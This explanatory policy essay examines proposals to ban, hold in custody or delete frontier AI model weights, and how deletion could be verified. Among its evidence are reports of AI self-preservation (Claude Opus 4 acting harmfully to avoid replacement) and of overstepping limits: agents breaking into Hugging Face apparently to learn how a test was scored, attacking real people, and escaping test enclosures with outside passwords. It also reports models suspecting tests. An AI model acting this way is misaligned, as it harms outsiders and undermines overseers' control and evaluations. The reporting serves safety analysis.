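In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that provides for destroying AI systems but bases this on their capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency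 would supervise the destruction of such systems.

The number of existing models this would affect depends on how the agency interpreted "match" and "easily". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the first test as exceeding human ability, which would cover fewer models. The agency would also have milder options. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it could order systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative.

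The sponsors argue mainly that AI is dangerous. In a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they cite recent incidents in which AI systems broke into other companies' computers, and developers' past promises to stop if they could not operate safely. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide wrote about it, and the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

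Other advocates of a halt stop short of deletion. A research agenda from MIRI describes a moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems, which is broader than the draft agreement MIRI researchers later wrote. PauseAI uses the same 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as Stop AI's first limit but applies it to new training. It would also have an international agency approve deployments after testing for dangerous capabilities, so a model that failed could be kept out of use without being deleted. The demand at a July 2026 march in San Francisco was narrower still. Sloan (2026) recounts in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that the marchers wanted the head of every major AI company to commit to pausing frontier model development if all the others credibly did the same.

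## Keeping the weights in custody for restricted use

Governments that consider old models too risky to leave on sale may still not want to lose them permanently. Custody would keep at least one copy of the weights, and proposals differ mainly in who could later access that copy.

### Who would hold the weights

The simplest form of custody leaves the sealed weights with the developer. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors could seal the drive and check the seal on each visit. The developer would still have physical control of the weights and could break the seal if it were willing to be caught.

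A regulator could also encrypt the sealed copy and keep the key. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar scheme for future models, called model locking. AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the developer could test the model but not deploy it elsewhere until an oversight body released the key. Developers trained existing models without such chips, so they already have readable copies.

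The United States and China could instead share control of the weights, so that neither could open them alone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions a broader version, in which countries hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt AI development by withholding its key. Finke assumes that countries won't have this power, because the infrastructure for it doesn't exist yet.

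An international body could also hold the weights in escrow, keeping them as a third party on agreed conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recalls President Eisenhower's similar suggestion of an international "nuclear bank" with custody of fissile material. A powerful state might take its deposit back by force. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers escrow for money and other resources, suggests that the custodian might destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed the attempt. With weights, that would work only if the state had kept no other copy.

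Approved users could send requests to a monitored data centre and get answers back without receiving the weights. The operator would run the model, and inspectors would control which chips it ran on and who could use it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to enforce this. One is to encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, so inspectors would know where all of the model's inference takes place. The other is to run most of the model in ordinary data centres but run a small, essential part, such as one layer, in a centre under international monitoring.

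The second method works only if nobody can replace the missing layer. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested how much training it takes to restore a model when some of its parameters are missing. In experiments on image recognition and video games, the difficulty depended less on how many parameters were missing than on their type and location. The paper concluded that splitting a model might work where training is very expensive. Training above-cap models is very expensive, but the experiments used much smaller networks, and a single layer might take fairly little compute to retrain.

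### Splitting the key

Parties that share custody of the weights can encrypt the whole file and divide the key instead of dividing the terabyte of weights. The key is a very large number. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for dividing it in 1979, which can let any two of three parties recover the key but none recover it alone.

Suppose that the parties are the United States, China and an international agency. The person or device that creates the key, *k*, also picks a random number, *a*, and uses the two to define a straight line:

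f(x) = k + a·x

The United States receives f(1), China f(2) and the agency f(3). If the key is 7 and the random number is 3, their shares are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine a line, so any two parties can work out where it crosses the vertical axis, which is the key. The United States and China would subtract 10 from 13 to get the slope, 3, and subtract 3 from 10 to get the key, 7. China alone would know only that k + 2a = 13, which fits many possible keys. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so a single share gives no information about the key.

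The number of shares required to open the file is a political choice. Requiring all three would give each party a veto, but losing one share would make the file permanently unreadable. Requiring only two would keep the weights recoverable if one share were lost, but either state could then open them with the agency's help against the other's wishes.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a larger version for a group of mostly allied countries that would build advanced AI together. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt them. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. If all nine countries named in the paper joined, any six could decrypt the weights, with or without the United States. But releasing weights would require a two-thirds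 majority vote, and the United States would have 52% of the votes, so the other members could decrypt the weights without having enough votes to authorize their release.

Split keys also need maintenance. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which considers using them to identify the owners of AI agents in China, lists the work of replacing and recovering keys and the risk that too few holders will be available when someone has a legitimate need. It also points out that the state would in practice appoint the holders, so their independence would depend on institutions rather than mathematics. An AI treaty would have the same problem if the agency's staff answered to one of the two states.

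Encryption protects only the copy that the parties encrypted, however well they manage the key. *The Closing Window* notes that developers train frontier models using many copies of the weights on different hardware and save many intermediate versions. Any unencrypted copy left over from training would still run without the key, and nobody can yet verify that none exist. Running the model also exposes the encrypted copy, because the machine normally needs the decrypted weights, and whoever controls the machine might copy them.

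Cryptographers have ways to avoid this last problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes splitting every parameter into shares that the parties compute with, or running the model in encrypted form so that reading its results requires every party's private key. Martic and colleagues proposed splitting models because they wanted something that would scale better than these methods. For now, the parties would have to decrypt the weights to use a large model, so a key split best suits a model they rarely or never intend to run.

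### Why keep them at all

The most general reason for keeping the weights is that governments may be wrong about the danger, or may learn to manage it. Finke expects governments to raise a compute cap as they become better prepared, and recommends an initial agreement of five years. A government that had kept its models in custody could then restore them in days instead of retraining them. That speed would also help a violator, so it matters who holds the keys.

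Custody would also preserve models for safety research. Finke's possible conditions for raising the cap include building a system above a given level of capability whose outputs researchers can fully explain, or one that withstands determined attempts to make it produce harmful output. Researchers would need capable models to develop and test methods for meeting these conditions, and under a strict cap the old models might be the only ones available. They could do some of this work through a monitored service. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes environments in which researchers can work with a model without direct access to its weights. Studying a model's internal calculations would require deeper access than ordinary customers get, though the custodian could run the analysis for the researchers.

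The remaining reason to keep the weights is defence. If a criminal group had a stolen copy of a model that was good at breaking into computers, companies might want a similar model to find and repair their own weaknesses first. This argument supports a service for vetted users but not sealed storage, because companies couldn't run a sealed model to find those weaknesses.

### Theft and unequal access

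Collecting the most capable models in a few places would make those places attractive to thieves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary that stole a country's best weights could erase years of technological advantage, strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that stopping determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help.

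The weights are already a target for theft, and today they sit on company servers that handle customer requests all day. An encrypted copy on a disconnected drive would be much harder to steal in usable form, because the thief would also need enough shares of the key. A model in use is more exposed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that someone with physical access to the chips could probably extract their private keys unless the chips had substantial protection. The theft objection to custody therefore applies mainly to letting many people use the model from many sites. It is relevant to the suggestion in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that an international project might send weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country.

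Whoever chose the approved users would also be deciding who gets an advantage. If the custodian served only American banks and Chinese ministries, other countries would be worse off than under a full exemption, which would at least let them buy access. *Beyond the Binary* asks whether the most capable models might eventually become unavailable to most of the world. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models without other arrangements would deepen poorer countries' dependence on infrastructure that a few owners control.

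One remedy is for the custodian to guard the weights but share the model's answers widely. Forethought proposes giving countries that agree not to train frontier models a share of the joint project's equity and cheap but restricted access to its model. It concedes that limiting the founders to a small group would be unjust to most of the world's population, but defends this as perhaps the only feasible option. Wider access would also bring back some of the risk of misuse, so a custodian would have to restrict some capabilities more than others.

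### The smallpox virus

The best precedent for custody is the smallpox virus, which two governments have kept for decades after the disease disappeared. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov (2022), in *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, report that 75 laboratories held the virus in 1975. By 1984 only two did, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow, so each Cold War rival had its own supply. Russia moved its stock to a centre called VECTOR in Siberia in 1994. Inspectors led by the World Health Organization (WHO) visit both sites every two years, and research with live virus needs WHO's permission.

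Custody of the smallpox virus was meant to end with its destruction. In 1986 a WHO committee concluded that nobody still needed the live virus. One member had consulted about 60 virologists, and only five wanted to keep it indefinitely. The committee later set a deadline of December 1993, then postponed it. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, chose June 1999. As that date approached, the Assembly extended the deadline to 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000). In 2011 it reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but set no date. In 2024 it endorsed keeping them, with a review planned for 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

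The custodians, the United States and Russia, had a strong interest in these delays. Both spoke in favour of keeping the virus, according to *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*, a report in the medical journal BMJ. There was also a scientific case for keeping it. Weinstein (2011) argued in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?* that the virus could still teach researchers about the human immune system. But Asher (2026) reports in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* that a 2010 review for WHO found no essential public health purpose for the stocks.

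Permitted uses expanded too. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* describes a WHO committee's proposals to let the two centres insert a marker gene into the virus and to let other laboratories work with fragments of up to 20% of its genome. WHO later adopted the 20% limit as a rule. After the 2011 review suggested that the research was nearly finished, the People's Health Movement complained in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the scope and number of projects were growing when they should have been falling towards zero.

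Still, live virus has officially stayed in two laboratories. A World Health Assembly resolution also attached conditions to the research, calling for regular inspections, annual reports and sharing the results with every member state. By the time of WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), American regulators had approved the first drug for smallpox, and most of WHO's advisers thought that developing further drugs still required live virus. A custodian of AI models could adopt similar conditions, but it should not expect a deletion date to hold if the states with the models can vote to extend it.

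Smallpox virus also survived outside the official stocks. On 1 July 2014, a scientist preparing to move laboratories in Bethesda, Maryland, found cardboard boxes in a cold storage room containing 327 old vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2016) dated the collection to between about 1946 and 1964 but could not find out who had made it. The agency had not searched all its laboratories in 1980, when WHO declared smallpox eradicated, or in 2003, when stricter American rules on dangerous pathogens took effect. Tests found live virus in all six vials, including a previously unknown strain, and American officials destroyed them in 2015 with WHO observers present.

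People on both sides of the smallpox debate can use this discovery. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, who work at VECTOR, argue that destroying the official samples is pointless because forgotten stocks may exist and the virus could be synthesised. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* argued earlier that destroying them would at least show that any new outbreak was deliberate. The forgotten vials weaken that argument, since one of them could have caused an outbreak by accident.

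The case for custody is weaker for AI models than for smallpox in one respect, because deleting every copy of a model would achieve more than destroying the virus samples. Laboratories can now make a smallpox-like virus from published information, whereas a compute cap would forbid anyone to retrain a deleted model. However, finding every copy of the weights would be harder than finding every virus sample, because copies need no special storage and cost almost nothing to make.

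### How developers restrict access now

Some AI companies already limit who may use their strongest models, though they choose the users themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a preview of its Claude Mythos model to a group that included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared an increase in large AI-driven cyberattacks. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the Project Glasswing programme. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

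9to5Mac (2026) reported that the expansion took the total to around 200 organisations in over 15 countries, about four times as many organisations as before. Anthropic had said a week earlier that it expected to offer models of the same class to all its customers within weeks, once it had stronger safeguards, but it kept later Mythos versions restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that American export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, that access returned for a set of US organisations, and that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations. Some users got Mythos 5 back only when the government approved it, so the government already had part of a custodian's power, although Anthropic kept the weights.

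OpenAI restricts particular capabilities rather than a whole model. The public version of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses advanced cyber requests, but vetted users can get wider cyber capabilities through a trusted-access programme. A custodian could likewise offer an old model for medicine or translation and reserve its hacking capabilities for vetted defenders, as long as the safeguards withstood attempts to get round them.

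In November 2025, Anthropic also promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It describes this as a low-cost step that would let it bring old models back. Continuing to serve them is more expensive, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. thezvi's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* said the policy went further than anything its author had seen at other AI companies. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, which includes interviewing the model about its retirement, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

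Anthropic gives a safety reason for the pledge, in addition to research and users' attachment to old models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when it had no other options, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement practices will make such behaviour less likely. More speculatively, it adds that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. An order to delete old models would force Anthropic to break its pledge, while sealed storage would only stop it from restoring a model whenever it chose. Escrow with an outside body could preserve the weights even if the company closed.

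## How dangerous the deployed models are

Letting old models keep running makes sense only if they are safe enough to run. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines the point at which they would not be in *The Closing Window*. He calls an AI system catastrophically dangerous if it meets any of four criteria:

1. It can cause catastrophic harm directly.
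2. It can substantially help in developing a system that could cause such harm.
3. Someone could modify it so that it could cause such harm directly.
4. Someone could modify it so that it could help develop such a system.

Barnett would let people keep using existing models because he thinks none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If one were, a ban on training would not be enough. Inspectors would have to look for forbidden uses, such as developing biological weapons, or check that chips ran only approved models. They would also have to watch small clusters, because a model that takes 10,000 chips to train can run on a few.

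He does not test this claim against particular models. He does not discuss the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face or GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. He writes of risks to national security and to humanity, but gives no figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic.

### Cyberattacks

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

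AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with much stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two models had solved it. The table combines those results with earlier ones from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

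| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

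AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run cost $168, so money would hardly limit an attacker with unrestricted access to the model.

Few attackers have that access, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder, and one of the Windows features that protect passwords was off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity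 test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautions that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own (Help Net Security).

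OpenAI had reached a similar view of Astra by September. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them, so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of an operating system.

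In an outside test reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the challenges classed as Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top class, Elite.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. OpenAI released it because it judged the safeguards sufficient, not because it thought the model incapable of serious harm. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters are meant to catch what the model fails to refuse.

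Models have also attacked outsiders when nobody told them to. In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved and that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. It later built decoy tests to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its safeguards, tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none.

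The attack was one of several such cases. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents took sustained action against real people. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company counts roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party.

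Some people think companies exaggerate how dangerous their models are. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics of Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview pointed to GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That shows Mythos Preview wasn't unique, but both models could be dangerous.

None of these attacks was a catastrophe. The worst recent case may be an AI-powered hack of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which disabled some of its online services for days. Barnett's claim therefore still holds on hacking for models as companies offer them to the public, but partly because of safeguards and security staff. A treaty that exempted Astra would depend on both.

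### Biological weapons

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1. It does not treat the model as having reached CB-2, because the model's weaknesses limit how far it could replace scarce human experts.

The company reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on demanding scientific tasks. Thirteen of the 16 people who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.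 But they rated no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. The model seems to save experts a lot of time without yet giving them a workable plan. The graders judged written reports, so the exercise shows little about how much the model would help in a laboratory.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have crossed it. Anthropic can also change its thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated one for novel weapons.

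CB-2 is too high a threshold for Barnett's first criterion. A model could meet the criterion without inventing anything, if it gave a group the help it needed to make a known weapon. Smallpox, for example, is a known pathogen, and its release could be catastrophic. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 5.5 as CB-1 doesn't establish that the model could give that much help, but it means the company won't rule out serious help with known weapons.

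The safety of deployed models also depends on safeguards, which have had gaps. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were missing from conversations with contractors for 11 months. Monitoring has had some success. CBS News reports in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because the model ran on servers where the company could see and refuse requests.

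### Help with AI research

Barnett's second criterion is the hardest to apply, partly because he words it in two ways. In his introduction, a system qualifies if it can "substantially aid" in developing a directly harmful one. Later he describes models that can automate AI research enough to lead to such a system. This second version requires much more than the first, which the best current models may already meet.

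In September, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its research staff, and that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Six weeks later, METR published an 11-week investigation inside the company. The investigation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

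The two findings are closer than they look, because Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If that share applies to the whole increase above the old pace, the pace with AI's contribution alone would be

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

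times the old one. That is below 2, but the same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's confidence interval and 2.4 at the top. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seems to have been crossed.

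The estimate of 1.9 depends heavily on the method used. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which makes the work hard for outsiders to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that the details could show other companies how to speed up too.

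People remain in charge of the research. McCandlish notes that METR concluded AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, yet the models improved only about twice as fast as before. Either people overestimate how much the model helps them, or something else slows the research.

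If old models doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a developer under MIRI's freeze would need half as long to match Grok 4 within the compute cap. METR's estimate makes a doubling believable for a company with Anthropic's staff and chips. But the treaty would also restrict algorithmic research, so the models would have less of it to speed up.

The models behind most of this acceleration were unreleased when METR studied them, so a rule that withdrew only public models would not affect these. The case for exempting current models because they have been widely used without disaster doesn't extend to internal models, which have not been in wide use.

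### What a modified model could do

The last two criteria make more sense if they are limited to changes that a treaty would permit or fail to detect. Taken literally, they would cover almost any model, since someone with enough chips could keep training it until it became dangerous.

One such change is to remove the safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it offers to vetted organisations, share an underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When Fable's filters detect a forbidden request about hacking or biology, an older model answers instead. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without those filters and without training it further, so AISI's results with safeguards disabled matter for a treaty even though ordinary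 customers can't reproduce them.

Further training can also change a model quickly. In AISI's tests, the later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones twice as often as the first, and it completed Cooling Tower, which the first version could not. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between. AISI does not say how much computation the update took, so it's unclear whether the freeze's limit of 10²³ FLOP would have prevented it. More computation at inference also improves performance. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

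A test of one version would therefore not be a reliable basis for exempting the next. A treaty could require a new test after every update, including small updates that the MIRI draft would allow without approval.

### What defenders would lose

Withdrawing a model takes it away from the people who use it for protection. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used successive versions of Claude to search its code for flaws. One of its engineers says that Mythos 5.2 found flaws at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. A security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found.

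The value of this depends on whether attackers lose access too. Defenders would be worse off if criminals still had a stolen copy or an open model nearly as good. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. If nobody could use such models, defenders would need them less.

Repairs such as Mozilla's also remain in place after the model is withdrawn. Governments could give defenders a few months to search important software for flaws before withdrawing a model. That would not help with code written afterwards, but many of the defences Haigh recommends, such as passkeys, backups and faster updates, don't require a powerful model.

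The argument that models help defenders is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within hours, but a country would need much longer to produce and distribute a vaccine, even if a model helped design it.

### Withdrawal by compute or by capability

A government could choose which models to withdraw by training compute or by tested capability, and the two rules would remove different models. A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would remove GPT-4, although the best models of spring 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to AISI. A threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would leave Grok 4 available. It would also leave Astra available if OpenAI trained it with less compute than that, regardless of the company's own safety rating for the model.

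Training compute becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A year later, an equally capable model would need about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the slow rate, or about 3 × 10²³ at the fast rate, and the latter is below even MIRI's cap.

A capability rule could distinguish between models from the same company. Withdrawing every model that can solve Zero Energy would remove both versions of Astra but leave GPT-5.6 Sol available. Using The Last Ones as the test would also remove Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. For biology, Opus 5.5 would be withdrawn if the line were set at CB-1 but not if it were set at CB-2. Choosing the line would be as political as choosing a compute cap, and companies would have more ways to dispute the result.

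Governments would also have to decide whether to test models with their safeguards on. That suits the risk of misuse by customers, since the public gets the models with safeguards. To assess the risks from theft and from use inside the company, governments would have to test without safeguards, and by that standard OpenAI's rating of Astra would already put it at risk of withdrawal.

Tests can also miss danger. Barnett warns that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities and that it is hard to translate a score into a level of risk. A company that wanted to keep its product would have little reason to draw out the model's full abilities, so someone else would have to run the test. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* reports that up to 43% of automated behaviour checks on Fable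 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 showed possible signs that the model suspected a test.

The suspicion complicates an otherwise encouraging result from Anthropic, which ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened enclosure. A model could solve most of them only by escaping the enclosure. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside it in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If the improvement is real, a treaty that exempted old models and banned new ones could preserve some of the worst-behaved models. A capability test alone would not reveal this, because it doesn't measure how a model tends to behave.

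Training compute and testing work better together. Governments could use training compute to decide which old models to test, and the test results to decide which to withdraw. A model just above the compute line would then be tested instead of automatically withdrawn, so an error of a factor of two or three in its estimated training compute would matter much less.

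## Whether deletion of weights can be verified

If a government orders a company to delete a model, other governments will want evidence that the company obeyed. They might want to know that a particular storage device no longer holds the weights, that no other copy exists, or that nobody is running the model. Engineers can prove that a device is empty under the right conditions, but nobody knows how to prove that no other copy exists. Checks on what chips are running have worked well in experiments, but they cover only the chips that inspectors know about.

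### Proving that a device is empty

An inspector can't rely on a drive's own report of its contents, because the drive's owner may control the software that produces the report. A proof of secure erasure avoids this problem. The verifier sends enough random data to fill all the device's writable memory, then requests it back. A device that returns every bit correctly had no room left for its old contents. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik proposed the method for small devices such as sensors.

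Suppose a device has eight bits of memory, and three of them hold a secret. The verifier sends 10110010. A device that overwrites all eight bits can send back 10110010. A device that keeps its three secret bits has room for only five new ones, so at best it has a one in eight chance of giving the right answer. If it keeps *k* old bits, its chance is at best 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for 20 bits. A one-terabyte model has eight trillion bits, so no useful part of it could survive the test by luck.

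The data must be random. If the verifier sent enough zeros to fill a large drive, the device could record only that the data was all zeros, keep most of its old contents and still reply correctly.

Perito and Tsudik's proof holds regardless of the device's computing power, but it assumes that the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device communicates with no one else during the test. Perito and Tsudik were worried about malicious software on a device whose owner wanted it clean. Under a deletion order, the owner is the suspect and may be able to alter the hardware. Perito and Tsudik note that software checks cannot in general overcome such alterations, so inspectors would also have to examine the equipment.

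Later work relaxed the assumption about communication. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols and proves them secure even when the device has outside accomplices. One technique in this field is to time the replies, since a distant accomplice would answer too slowly.

The basic test is slow for large amounts of storage. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, filling one terabyte takes about 13 minutes, and reading it back takes just as long. Testing a data centre with 100 petabytes of storage would take about five years over a single link, though many drives could be tested at once. Perito and Tsudik suggest having the device return only a short value calculated from its memory. That saves time, but the proof then depends on limits to the device's computing power.

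If nobody needs the drive afterwards, inspectors can watch workers shred it, much as arms inspectors have watched the destruction of missiles.

### Copies elsewhere

Even if every drive the company presents passes the test, the company might have kept the weights on another drive. The protocols from Bursuc and colleagues stop an accomplice from helping a device fake its erasure, but the accomplice could still keep the weights and send them back the next day. Inspectors could prove that a copy exists by finding one, but to prove that none exists, they would need to know about every storage device in the world.

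Even an honest company might have trouble deleting everything, because training leaves many copies and intermediate versions of the weights. A version saved shortly before the end of training could be nearly as good as the finished model, so the company would have to find and delete such versions too. Inspectors may also need the intermediate versions to check how much computation a past run used, in which case they would have to finish checking before the company deleted anything.

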